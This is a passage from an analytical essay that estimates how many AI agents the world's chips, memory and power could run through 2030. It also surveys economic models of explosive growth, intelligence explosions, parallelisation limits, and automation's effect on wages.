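| All agents running nonstop, 1,800 hours per human worker | 160–830 million |
| A fifth of computing power serves paying customers | 32–166 million |
| 72% of that is in the United States | 23–120 million |

On Barak's path, the number of virtual workers reaches 25 million in year 7 and 102 million in year 9, so by the end of 2027 American hardware could run about as many as his model has after seven to nine years. His claim is about workers that employers have put to use, and there may be far fewer of those than the chips could run. Still, a shortage of chips seems unlikely to hold back the early part of the decade he models.

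### Why other counts differ

Counts differ partly because analysts define a worker differently. In *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, a digital employee works eight hours a day with little supervision, planning and carrying out rough requests, such as one for a report on competitors. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate converts any token into a fraction of a working day, including tokens that ChatGPT generates for recipes.

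Counting tokens gives a very high number of virtual workers for 2026 if the model is efficient. Epoch AI estimated that all of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB300, could together produce about 20 billion tokens a second, or 1,700 trillion a day, if they ran Kimi K2.6, an open model with 32 billion active parameters. At GPT-5's rate of 0.8 to 8 million tokens per working day, that would be enough for 220 million to 2.2 billion workers. But the estimate assumes short requests, with about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Agents keep far longer histories in memory, so the same chips would run fewer of them.

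AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress, projects fewer but much faster workers. By the end of 2027 in the scenario, a leading company uses 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed. Together they do as much thinking as 50 million people who never stop, or about 240 million who work 1,800 hours a year. The estimate depends on specialised inference chips and large gains in algorithmic efficiency during 2027, so it is as speculative as the rest of the scenario.

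*Does U.S. have enough AI capacity for agents?* reports an estimate by the bank Barclays of 1.5 to 22 billion agents. The low figure is based on expensive models such as OpenAI's o1, and the high one on cheap models such as DeepSeek R1. Barclays measured the gain from cheaper models in additional users, so an agent in its count seems to be a service that someone uses occasionally. A service used for a few minutes a day takes a tiny fraction of the capacity that a full-time virtual worker would need.

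| Estimate | Hardware | What counts as one | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | OpenAI's inference chips, 2025 | A day's work on tasks GPT-5 can do | 7 million |
| Li and Bye, best models | Memory shipped 2025–2027 | A full-time employee's hours | 140–700 million |
| Li and Bye, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Memory shipped 2025–2027 | A full-time employee's hours | 8 billion |
| AI 2027 | 6% of one company's computing power, end of 2027 | A copy at 50 times human speed | 1 million |
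| *Does U.S. have enough AI capacity for agents?* | The AI industry's inference chips | Apparently, a service people use on and off | 1.5–22 billion |

Most of the disagreement in the table comes from definitions, the choice of model and the date. The supply of chips is fairly well known. For example, Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips shipped so far have a total memory bandwidth of 68 to 75 million terabytes a second, a range of about 10%.

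### Whether anyone will pay for them

Li and Bye ask whether there will be paid work for so many agents. If a fifth of the computing power serves paying customers at current prices, AI companies would take in between $2.6 trillion and $5.3 trillion a year. The leading developers' revenue has recently grown about fivefold a year, faster than at any company of their size in history. Even at that pace, it would reach only about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. Unless customers spent several times more than this trend implies, companies would have to leave much of the hardware idle or sell its use cheaply. Li and Bye call demand growth the key uncertainty and raise the possibility of a glut.

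The revenue figures imply a price for an agent's time. A fifth of 33 to 171 million agents, running all year, supply about 58 to 300 billion hours. If the lower revenue figure goes with the lower number of agents, and the higher revenue figure with the higher number, customers pay about $45 an hour in the first case and $18 in the second. Those prices are well above the $1 to $10 that Epoch AI calculated for GPT-5, but that calculation covered only the text the model writes, and an agent's bill normally includes the text it reads as well. An agent that does 1.8 hours of human work per hour of running costs much less than an engineer paid $50 to $100 an hour, but one that does only 11 minutes of human work in that hour can cost more than the engineer for the same work.

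A reader of the newsletter objected that prices would not stay at their current level, since they had been halving every quarter. If an agent's time cost 13 times less, the same number of agents would bring in $200 to $400 billion a year, which revenue could easily reach if it kept to its trend. Companies that had bought chips hoping for trillions of dollars would then make heavy losses, even if every agent were busy.

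In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. But token counts are a poor guide to useful work. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* covers data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. In August, agents on OpenRouter used 7.3 trillion tokens and people used 1.4 trillion, but more than 85% of the agents' tokens came from text they had already processed and were reading again. Excluding those, the agents used at most 1.1 trillion.

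Demand also depends on whether the agents are good enough to hire. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a test from November 2026 in which six models, including the two leading ones, attempted real tasks from Epoch's work. None of them met Epoch's standard for an employee.

### How fast the number grows

According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, doubling about every five and a half months. The chips' peak computing power grew only 2.6-fold, doubling about every nine months.

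The two rates differ because agents depend heavily on memory. Li's index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each agent has 262,000 tokens in its cache and processes about 1,000 new ones. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on the study, explains that the index also accounts for memory speed and the links between chips. By this measure, one GB300 equals eight H200s, which are Nvidia chips of the previous generation. Blackwell chips supplied about 73% of the world's capacity for agents in mid-2026 but only 50% of its peak computing power.

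In a test with the model Kimi K3, a GB300 handled about half the work that the index predicted. If other chips fall short by the same proportion, the number of agents halves but the growth rate stays the same.

| What grew | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computing power of the chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 times |
| Peak computing power of all chips sold, to mid-2026 | 2.6 times |
| Memory bandwidth shipped with AI chips | 4.0–4.5 times |
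| Capacity to run agents, to mid-2026 | 4.6 times |

AI 2027 assumed that the world's stock of AI computing power would grow 2.25-fold a year, and Epoch AI found that it tripled in 2025. Both rates exceed the 2.1-fold annual growth at which Barak's virtual workforce, starting from 100,000, would outnumber the human workforce in ten years.

The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen faster still. Epoch AI's *The plunging price of thought*, published in September 2026, found that the cost of reaching fixed scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, from 2023 on. The research group MIT FutureTech estimates that it falls five- to tenfold a year.

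### Why the growth rates don't multiply

Better chips are one reason prices fall, so multiplying the 4.6-fold growth in capacity by the 13-fold fall in price would count the improvement in chips twice. The result, about 60-fold a year, would overstate growth in the number of virtual workers.

If spending on chips doubles in a year and capacity grows 4.6-fold, each dollar buys 2.3 times as much capacity. The 13-fold fall in price already includes that 2.3, which leaves a factor of about 5.7 for everything else, mainly more efficient software. The number of workers of fixed quality then grows about 26-fold (4.6 × 5.7), the same as the growth in spending times the fall in price (2 × 13). If part of the fall in price comes from sellers accepting lower profit margins, even 26 is too high, because a discount doesn't let a chip run more agents.

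The 26-fold figure also holds only if customers accept last year's quality. Many switch to the newest model, which may need as much computing per task as the old one did, or more. Barak's trade-off between number and quality applies here. If customers take the whole software gain as quality, the number of workers at the frontier grows only as fast as hardware capacity, or more slowly if better models use more memory per session.

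Token prices are even less suitable for projecting the number of workers, because workers are paid for finished tasks. In *Compute as People*, caseymilkweed noted that the price of a million tokens from a model of GPT-4's standard fell from about $40 to $0.10 in less than two years, and assumed that the number of virtual workers would grow in proportion to the fall in cost. If costs keep falling tenfold a year, computing power that could automate 1% of knowledge workers in 2025 could automate 10% in 2026 and all of them in 2027. But if tokens become ten times cheaper while a new model uses five times as many per attempt and fails half the time, a finished task costs the same as it did when the old model always succeeded. Epoch AI's 13-fold figure avoids this problem because it holds performance fixed, though test questions have little in common with a week of office work.

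Growth in hardware capacity, recently three- to fivefold a year, is therefore the better guide to how fast the number of frontier agents can grow. The number of agents that only have to match an older model could plausibly grow ten- to twentyfold a year, as long as spending on chips keeps rising.

### Chips, memory and power to 2030

Growth in chip capacity will probably slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity for agents as those sold a year earlier, so new supply is growing more slowly than total capacity did. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, the move from the H200 to the GB300 raised capacity per chip by a factor of eight, which was unusually large, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's next platform, Vera Rubin, to raise it by a factor of about 2.2.

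The table below projects the end-of-2027 range of 33 to 171 million agents forward to the end of 2030. It assumes that the computing power of chips sold grows 2.5-fold a year until then, that no chip is retired, and that an agent needs as much computing power in 2030 as in 2027.

| Computing power of chips sold each year after 2027 | Growth in the total by end of 2030 | Agents running at once |
|---|---|---|
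| Stays at the 2027 level | 2.8 times | 92–480 million |
| Grows 1.5-fold a year | 5.3 times | 170–900 million |
| Grows 2.5-fold a year | 15.6 times | 0.5–2.7 billion |

Even without further growth in chip sales, the first row allows roughly three times as many agents as in 2027. However, chips wear out, and some sit in warehouses. Epoch AI notes that its memory figures cover chips shipped, some of which companies may never install.

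High-bandwidth memory is currently the tightest constraint. Micron, which makes it, expects shortages of memory and storage to get worse in 2027 and 2028, according to Tom's Hardware. Memory makers already put AI data centres ahead of other customers, so a larger share for AI would leave even less for computers and phones. Models that need less memory per token would ease the shortage sooner than new factories could.

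Electricity could become the tighter limit by 2030. In the International Energy Agency's base case, the world's data centres use about 945 terawatt-hours that year, more than double the current level, Firstpost reports. That is an average of 108 gigawatts, of which more than 54 would be new. The agency also warns that slow grid connections and supply problems could hold projects back.

The number of agents that can run on the available power depends on how many each megawatt can support. Agents per megawatt is the main measure in the agent hardware benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems. The benchmark replays the recorded work of coding agents and finds the largest number of agents that a system can serve at an acceptable speed. In the first results, Blackwell systems scored well above the previous generation.

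Suppose a GB300 uses 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, and holds eight sessions, as in the earlier example. A megawatt then supports 4,000 agents, and 54 gigawatts support about 216 million, if all of the new power goes to running them. That is more than the upper estimate for 2027 but only about a twelfth of the 2.7 billion at the top of the table. Reaching 2.7 billion by 2030 would require either far more electricity for data centres than the agency expects or about twelve times as many agents per megawatt. A 2.2-fold gain per chip is far too small, especially if the new chips draw more power, so most of the improvement would have to come from models that need less memory and computation for the same work.

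## Virtual workers that pay for and design more virtual workers

The projections to 2030 took growth in chip sales as given, much as Barak took the doubling of virtual workers as given. But companies buy chips because they expect to earn money with them, partly from paid work by AI. In some economic models, the number of virtual workers therefore depends on what they produce. Part of the income from their work buys more chips, which run more virtual workers. Some virtual workers may also do AI research, which lets the same chips run more copies.

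### Machines that take jobs as computers get cheaper

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), built an early model of this kind. It is a Cobb–Douglas economy in which labour can come from people or from machines intelligent enough to replace them. Ordinary computers enter the formula separately, as tools that make other inputs more productive. While computers are expensive, investors build no machine workers, because a computer earns more as a tool than as a replacement for a person. Once computers are cheap enough for both uses to pay equally well, investors build as many machine workers as the economy can use. Steady growth is then

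g = (g_A + α·g_H + γ·d) / (1 − β − γ)

Here g_A is the growth rate of general technology, g_H is the growth rate of the human population, and d is the rate at which computers get cheaper. α, β and γ are the exponents on human labour, ordinary capital and computers. The denominator is below 1 because extra output is reinvested in more capital and computers, which in turn produce more output.

Hanson assumed that technology grows 1% a year, population grows 1.5% a year, and computer prices halve every two years, which makes d about 35%.

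| | No machine workers | Machines can do every job | People keep some jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent on human labour (α) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Exponent on computers (γ) | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Growth per year | 4.3% | 45% | 31% |
| Time for output to double | 16 years | 18 months | 27 months |

Growth rises tenfold for two reasons. Cheaper computers contribute 0.7 percentage points to the numerator at first, but 9.4 points once the exponent on human labour applies to machines instead. The denominator also falls from 0.48 to 0.23, so each point in the numerator adds about twice as much growth. The result depends heavily on how fast computer prices fall. If they halved every four years instead of every two, growth with machine workers would be about 25%.

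In this simple version, computers become able to do every human job at once. Hanson's second version ranks jobs by how large an advantage people have over computers. Machines start with the jobs where that advantage is smallest and take on jobs where it is larger as computers get cheaper. He estimates that machines could go from doing a quarter of job types to three-quarters in four years. This assumes that the human advantage is three times as large at the three-quarters point as at the one-quarter point, and that output per person grows by 22% a year over that period.

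For the boundary to move that far, output per person divided by the price of computers has to rise ninefold. A factor of three comes from the larger human advantage, and another factor of three comes from the jobs left to people earning only a third as large a share of national income. The price of computers falls to a quarter of its starting level in four years, and economic growth provides the remaining factor of 2.25.

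Growth of 22% a year is a high assumption for the period before machines do most jobs, but it affects the timing less than one might expect. If output per person grew at 2% a year instead, the same move would take about six years. The size of the human advantage matters more. If that advantage were a hundred times as large at the upper boundary, the move would take nearly 16 years at 2% growth.

Hanson calls his parameters conservative, and in one respect they are, since doubling every input in his economy less than doubles output. But he also assumes, less conservatively, that capital never wears out and that new computers start work as soon as they are paid for. He cited a projection from historical growth rates, with wide uncertainty, that the world economy would begin to double every year or two around 2025, but that date has passed without such a change.

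### Building workers by investment

Hanson's growth rate depends on computers continuing to get cheaper. Erdil and Besiroglu show that growth could be very fast even if computer prices and technology didn't change, as long as a virtual worker is cheap enough to begin with.

Suppose the economy invests a share s_K of its output in ordinary capital and a share s_L in virtual workers, which cost c each. Every year it adds s_K·Y of capital and s_L·Y/c workers. The ratio of new capital to new workers is always s_K·c/s_L, and after enough years the total stocks have nearly the same ratio, because the additions dwarf what was there at the start. With the Cobb–Douglas function Y = A·K^a·L^(1−a), capital grows at the rate

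s_K·Y/K = s_K·A·(L/K)^(1−a)

Replacing L/K with s_L/(s_K·c) gives the long-run growth rate:

g = A·s_K^a·(s_L/c)^(1−a)

Output, capital and virtual workers all grow at this rate indefinitely. Extra lathes no longer bring diminishing returns, because investment supplies the machinists too.

Erdil and Besiroglu start from a total saving rate, s, and the fraction of savings that goes to AI, f. Their equation reduces to the same formula when s_L = s·f and s_K = s·(1−f). Growth is fastest when f equals the exponent on labour, which they set at 0.7. They use US figures for 2019 (output of $20 trillion, capital of $70 trillion and 180 million workers) to calculate that A is about 2,337. If the economy saves 20% of its output, long-run growth is then about 254/c^0.7, with c in dollars.

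| Cost per virtual worker | What the cost represents | Virtual workers bought in the first year | Long-run growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | Computing for one brain, central estimate | 187 million | 30% |
| $115,000 | The same, plus a $100,000 robot | 24 million | 7% |
| $150,000 | Computing for one brain, high estimate | 19 million | 6% |

At $15,000 each, one year's investment buys more virtual workers than the United States had human workers, while at $150,000 each it would take nearly ten years of the same investment. Since growth varies with c^0.7, a tenfold fall in cost raises growth fivefold. Erdil and Besiroglu report that the price of computing has halved about every two and a half years, so a cost of $150,000 would take about eight years to fall to $15,000. They leave robots out of the calculation but mention that industrial robots cost around $100,000 each. The robot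 row shows how much leaving them out could matter for physical work.

The growth rates in the table ignore depreciation, which is a serious omission for chips. If chips lose a fifth of their capacity each year and other capital loses a twentieth, growth at $15,000 per worker falls from 30% to about 16%, and 30% growth requires a cost of about $8,500 per worker. Above roughly $49,000 per worker, a saving rate of 20% is too low to replace worn-out capital, so the growth never starts. Erdil and Besiroglu respond that a saving rate of 40%, which some East Asian countries have reached, would offset depreciation of 30% a year. Their model also holds the price of computing fixed, although trying to buy 187 million virtual workers in a year would surely raise it.

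Another doubt concerns what all this output would consist of. When a population doubles, output can double because twice as many people want food and houses. Virtual workers don't consume, so the same number of people would each have to find uses for far more goods. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that this makes explosive growth harder unless AI also speeds up research, but they reply that raising everybody to the living standard of a rich country's wealthiest residents would multiply output many times over without any new technology.

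### How much weight the objections carry

Erdil and Besiroglu call growth "explosive" when world output in a year is more than 30% above its previous peak. They consider nine reasons why it might not happen even if AI could do most or all jobs. They give a probability of 10–33% each to regulation, slow automation, shortages of land or energy, AI that doesn't reliably do what people want, and statistics that fail to record the growth. They give 1–10% each to a preference for human-made goods, unexpectedly hard research, physical limits, and the fact that earlier technologies didn't speed up growth.

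On regulation, they compare AI to nuclear weapons more than to nuclear power, because a country that held back would give up both wealth and military strength. They also cite England, which banned the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers got both out anyway, and Parliament had repealed the bans by the 1840s. The English example supports their forecast, which covers the century, better than it supports a ten-year forecast. The bans lasted for decades, and a rule that delayed AI workers for even one decade would make Barak's prediction wrong.

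Two of their objections are that some tasks may stay with people, either because AI is too unreliable to work unsupervised or because customers want a human teacher or therapist. If a quarter of tasks can't be automated and σ is one-third, which they consider pessimistic, output still rises eightfold once AI does everything else. For growth to average 30% a year, that rise would have to happen within about eight years. The calculation also assumes unlimited AI work on the automated tasks. If AI supplied only nine times as much work as people do now, output could rise at most tenfold, even with no human tasks left.

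They give a similar answer to the objection that automation could be slow. If output rose 10,000-fold over 80 years, it would grow by only 12% a year, but they think the gap between AI's first noticeable effect on the economy and full automation could last 30 to 40 years at most. Even if AI took over tasks at a constant pace, most of the growth would come near the end, when the last bottlenecks disappear.

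New factories and data centres also take time to build. Erdil and Besiroglu model this as a lag between saving and investment and find that it reduces growth only slightly, though their equations give a larger effect when the lag is long. Growth of 30% falls to about 23% if investment takes a year to move halfway to its new level after savings change, and to 17% if it takes three years. For comparison, China's economy has sustained growth of about 10% a year and reached about 15% in its best years.

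If the nine objections were independent, their ranges would leave a 9–57% chance that none of them applied. Erdil and Besiroglu settle on 33–66% because they argue that the objections tend to hold or fail together. If AI turned out to be very good at solving problems, for example, it would help get around several bottlenecks at once. That is a fair point, but nobody can measure how strong the correlation is, so their final range is mainly a judgement.

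### The comparison with the Industrial Revolution

The Industrial Revolution raised the world's economic growth rate about tenfold, and Erdil and Besiroglu argue that AI could do the same.

Their explanation is that for most of history, technology limited how many people the land could feed. Better farming allowed more people to live, more people had more ideas, and some of those ideas improved farming. This feedback weakened when population growth slowed in richer countries and extra output stopped producing extra people. Income per person in the leading economies has since grown by around 2% a year, even as electricity, cars and computers arrived. If investors could build workers, more output would again lead to more minds looking for ideas.

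Growth then keeps accelerating if r + d is greater than 1, instead of settling at a constant rate as in the accumulation formula. The return on research, r, measures how much productivity rises as research grows. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate of 0.32 for the US economy. The returns to scale, d, measure how much output rises when the economy builds more of everything it can build, including virtual workers. With r at 0.32, d has to exceed 0.68, so doubling the machines and virtual workers has to raise output by at least 60%. This condition is easily met if AI can do every job, but d could be much lower if people still have to do some essential tasks.

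The historical evidence is open to dispute. Figures for output before 1800 are rough, and some economists explain the acceleration by better institutions rather than by larger populations. Erdil and Besiroglu also note that growth has run into a new bottleneck before. From the size of past accelerations, they estimate a 40% chance that another would appear before growth rose tenfold, though they think the true chance is lower.

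### Better algorithms run more copies

Research on AI itself could feed back faster than research in general, because a better algorithm needs no new factory before it can run more virtual workers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model a moment when AI can fully replace human AI researchers. The number of AI researchers that a company can run is

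copies = A·K/c

In this formula, A is the quality of the algorithms, K is inference compute and c is the computing power that one copy needs. If a company's chips run a million copies and better algorithms double A, the same chips can then run two million.

The extra copies then work on improving A further. Progress is held back because good ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve and because researchers duplicate one another's work. Whitfill and Wu model the yearly improvement in A as proportional to A^φ·F^λ, where F is total research effort. A lower φ means ideas get harder to find more quickly, and a lower λ means more duplication.

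Suppose first that researchers are the only input to research. F then grows in proportion to A, and the percentage growth rate of A is proportional to A^(φ+λ−1). With φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.7, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by 15%, so each doubling takes less time than the last. With λ = 0.3, each doubling lowers the growth rate by 13%, and progress slows even though the number of researchers keeps rising. Full automation of research is therefore not enough for an *intelligence explosion*, in which algorithms improve faster and faster.

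Hanson tried a related feedback, in which technology improves with production experience. When he lowered the exponent on human labour from 0.25 to 0.241, the doubling time of output fell from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24, no steady growth rate existed. Nobody can measure the exponent that precisely, so the result reflects the formula more than the economy.

### When experiments run short of chips

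AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu therefore make F depend on both research compute and the work of human and AI researchers, and hold the supply of chips fixed. Whether progress accelerates depends on how easily more thinking can replace experiments.

| Elasticity between compute and researchers (σ) | Condition for an intelligence explosion |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |
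| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − γ)·λ > 1, where γ is the weight on compute |
| Below 1 | φ > 1 |

When σ is below 1, the scarcer input, here computing power, again limits the total. An explosion then requires ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because it would mean that a constant staff of human researchers was enough to cause an explosion.

Progress can speed up a great deal even when there is an upper limit. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a case where σ is about 0.83 and unlimited AI researchers speed up progress about 30-fold on a fixed stock of chips. If the formula weights compute and researchers equally, a thousand times as many researchers speed up progress about 10-fold, and a million times as many speed it up 24-fold. With σ at 0.5, unlimited researchers only double the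 pace. The difference between 0.83 and 0.5 would be hard to detect in data, despite its large effect on the maximum speed-up.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing got much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies shifted strongly towards compute, which implies a σ of 2.58, high enough to permit an explosion. But larger models may need larger experiments. When they instead counted the near-frontier experiments a company could afford, rather than its raw computing power, they estimated σ at −0.10, which would rule out an explosion. A negative σ is impossible in the model, although this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

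The data are too limited to show which estimate is right. There are only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute. They assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites another estimate, that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed the same over the decade, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

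### Dividing research among millions of workers

Even with plenty of chips, a million researchers may not all find different useful things to do. The exponent λ allows for some duplication. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make progress ten times as fast, and a million times as many make it a thousand times as fast. The economist Phil Trammell argued in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (July 2026) that this pattern can't continue without limit.

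He gives the example of engineers trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could double its output in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test each improvement before starting the next. AI research also has steps that must happen in order. A training run consists of calculations that depend on earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once but don't make each run shorter. Researchers also have to avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and combine what they produce.

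Trammell therefore adds a quantity he calls parallelisation technology, meaning the tools and methods for dividing research and recombining the results. Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project, are an example. In his model, useful research effort equals the number of available researchers or the number these tools can keep usefully busy, whichever is smaller. The effect of automating research then depends on how fast the tools improve.

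| How fast parallelisation technology improves | What happens after AI takes over research |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as the supply of research effort | Progress accelerates as in the standard model |
| More slowly than research effort, but faster than technology itself | Progress still accelerates, but more slowly |
| Only fast enough to sustain steady growth | Progress may be faster than before but doesn't keep accelerating |

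Trammell does not claim that the limit will prevent an explosion. Copies of an AI start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment logs directly, so they may be much easier to coordinate than people. He therefore expects that switching from human to AI researchers could bring a large one-time gain. Each copy could also become a better researcher, which would speed up progress without adding more copies.

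Identical copies of an AI tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He thinks developers could eventually train AI teams to be more varied than human teams, but today's AI teams are much less varied.

Nobody has measured the limit on how many agents can usefully work on one problem. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time, such as making a small language model train more efficiently, and recording when extra agents stop helping. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how fast the limit moves. Until someone does this, the limit could be a thousand agents or a hundred million. His argument is a good reason not to convert a count of AI researchers directly into a speed of progress.

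### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

Cunningham and eight other economists tried to measure the whole loop. They ask whether progress would keep speeding up if the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing, which they call a *self-sustaining acceleration*. It happens if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

- the growth in algorithmic efficiency from each 1% of growth in research effort
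- the growth in research effort when AI becomes more capable
- the gain in AI capability when algorithms become more efficient

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. By their rough calculation, a one-point rise in the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. Engineers' reported gains from AI imply about 9% per point since coding agents came into use. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough, but they see signs that it is getting stronger.

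A gain of 9% where 15% is needed gives a product of about 0.6. Each improvement then leads to a second one 0.6 times as large, which leads to a third 0.36 times as large as the first, and so on, for a total of 2.5 times the original improvement. If the value stayed at 0.6 and staff and computing power kept growing at their usual rates, algorithmic efficiency would eventually grow about two and a half times as fast as it would without feedback, but its growth would not keep speeding up. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the same distinction with a "reproduction number" like the one used for epidemics. In that paper, progress can be rapid while the number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before any acceleration is visible.

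The inputs to the 15% threshold are uncertain. Published estimates of growth in algorithmic efficiency range from about threefold to tenfold a year. Suppose a third of research spending goes to staff, whose number grows 2.5-fold a year, and the rest to chips, whose number grows 3.3-fold. Research effort then grows about threefold a year. The first of the three quantities is therefore about 1 if efficiency grows threefold and about 2 if it grows tenfold. Other things being equal, the higher value would halve the productivity gain needed from AI and bring the threshold below 9%.

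The 9% figure is no more certain. It comes from reports of how much AI helps engineers, and faster coding may not speed up research as much if experiments are the bottleneck. Two of the economists, in a note for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The calculation also leaves out income from AI, the other half of the feedback. A company with better models earns more and can buy more chips, which help it train better models. Cunningham and colleagues add these economic loops to the research loop in a fuller version of their model, where the combined strength has to exceed 1. If the research loop supplies 0.6, the economic loops need to supply just over 0.4. Cunningham and colleagues don't estimate the strength of the economic loops, but they expect these loops to work more slowly than the research loop because chips and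 data centres take time to build.

An acceleration might also be short, because AI may be good at improving some parts of model training and not others. If two necessary steps each use half of the computing power and AI reduces one step's use to almost nothing, overall efficiency only doubles. A program that already runs at 50% of the hardware's maximum speed can also only become twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think that spurts of progress are likely, each ending when the easy part is done.

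AI could also become much better at AI research without becoming much better at other jobs, because algorithms for training models are easy to test automatically and the work of a manager or a nurse is not. If AI improved only at tasks that are easy to check, better algorithms would let chips run many more virtual workers of a given ability but would hardly widen the range of jobs they could do. In Barak's terms, N would rise much faster than Q.

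AI companies hold most of the data that could narrow these uncertainties. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between staff and different uses of chips, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. The economists found no data on how much inference compute companies use for their own research, which is the closest measure of how many AI researchers the companies already run.

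## Models in which task difficulty decides what AI takes over

More computing power can run more virtual workers, but it can also let AI do work it couldn't do before. Some models represent this second effect by ranking all the tasks in an economy by difficulty. AI can do every task below a certain point in the ranking, and the point moves up as computing power grows. Hanson ranked jobs by how large an advantage people have over computers, and Barak ranked tasks by length. In all such models, the speed of automation depends on how the tasks are spread across the range of difficulty. If many tasks are about equally difficult, a small increase in computing power can be enough for AI to take over all of them.

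### Tasks with and without a maximum difficulty

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, measure a task's difficulty by how much computation a machine needs to do it. This often differs from how hard people find the task. Adding up a column of numbers takes almost no computation, while walking over rough ground takes a great deal.

Their tasks are much smaller than the ones in a job description. Teaching economics, for example, breaks down into many steps such as recalling theories, reading students' faces and preparing slides. They argue that a new job such as writing prompts for AI only recombines small tasks that people already did, so the list of tasks can stay fixed.

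In this model, the automation index measures the hardest task that machines can do at a given time, and it grows exponentially. AGI (artificial general intelligence) arrives when machines can do every task that people can. Whether that happens depends on whether human tasks have a maximum complexity. They may have one, because the brain's computing capacity is finite. If they don't, some tasks will always be too complex for machines.

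Suppose the index grows tenfold every two years in two invented economies. In the bounded economy, tasks are spread evenly over five factors of ten in complexity, so each tenfold increase lets AI take over another fifth of all tasks. In the unbounded economy, each tenfold increase lets AI take over half of the remaining tasks.

| Year | Index | Tasks left to people, bounded | Tasks left to people, unbounded |
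|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 10 | 80% | 50% |
| 4 | 100 | 60% | 25% |
| 8 | 10,000 | 20% | 6% |
| 10 | 100,000 | 0% | 3% |
| 20 | 10 billion | 0% | 0.1% |

Automation finishes in year 10 in the bounded economy and never finishes in the unbounded one, even though AI can do a larger share of the tasks in the unbounded economy for at least the first eight years. A high share of automated tasks is therefore weak evidence that full automation is near.

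### Why wages can rise and then collapse

In Korinek and Suh's model, tasks substitute poorly for one another (σ is below 1), and a unit of capital does as much as a unit of labour on any automated task. The table below shows the results for one unit of labour, three units of capital and a σ of 0.5.

| Share of tasks automated | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
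| 25% | 1.7 | 1.7 | 96% |
| 50% | 3.0 | 2.3 | 75% |
| 60% | 3.6 | 2.0 | 57% |
| 75% | 4.0 | 1.0 | 25% |
| 100% | 4.0 | 1.0 | 25% |

In one model, automation at first raises wages because machines take over some tasks and people can concentrate on the rest. Once more than half of tasks are automated, wages fall because people crowd into too few tasks. When 75% are automated, capital and labour are equally scarce relative to the tasks they do, and from then on a worker earns the same as a unit of capital.

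More capital can postpone the fall in wages. When machines can do 75% of tasks, the wage is 1 if the economy has three units of capital and 4 if it has nine. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and capital accumulation. Wages fall when there are too few machines for all the tasks they could do, whereas people usually fear that there will be too many machines.

The threshold is the human workforce multiplied by Q − 1, which is also the limit on how many virtual workers an economy can use. To keep people scarce, capital has to grow about as fast as Q, or 1/u. In the unbounded economy above, u halves every two years, so capital would have to grow about 41% a year. If each tenfold increase in the index automated only a tenth of the remaining tasks, growth of about 5% a year would be enough. Wages can therefore rise forever if the tail of difficult tasks is thick enough.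 In the bounded economy, no amount of capital can keep people scarce once machines can do every task, and the wage in the worked example is then 1 with either 3 or 3,000 units of capital.

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios:

| Scenario | What happens to automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | A constant fraction of the remaining tasks each period, without end | Rise forever at about the pace of the past century |
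| Baseline AGI | Complete within 20 years | Collapse as full automation approaches |
| Aggressive AGI | Complete within 5 years | Collapse as full automation approaches |
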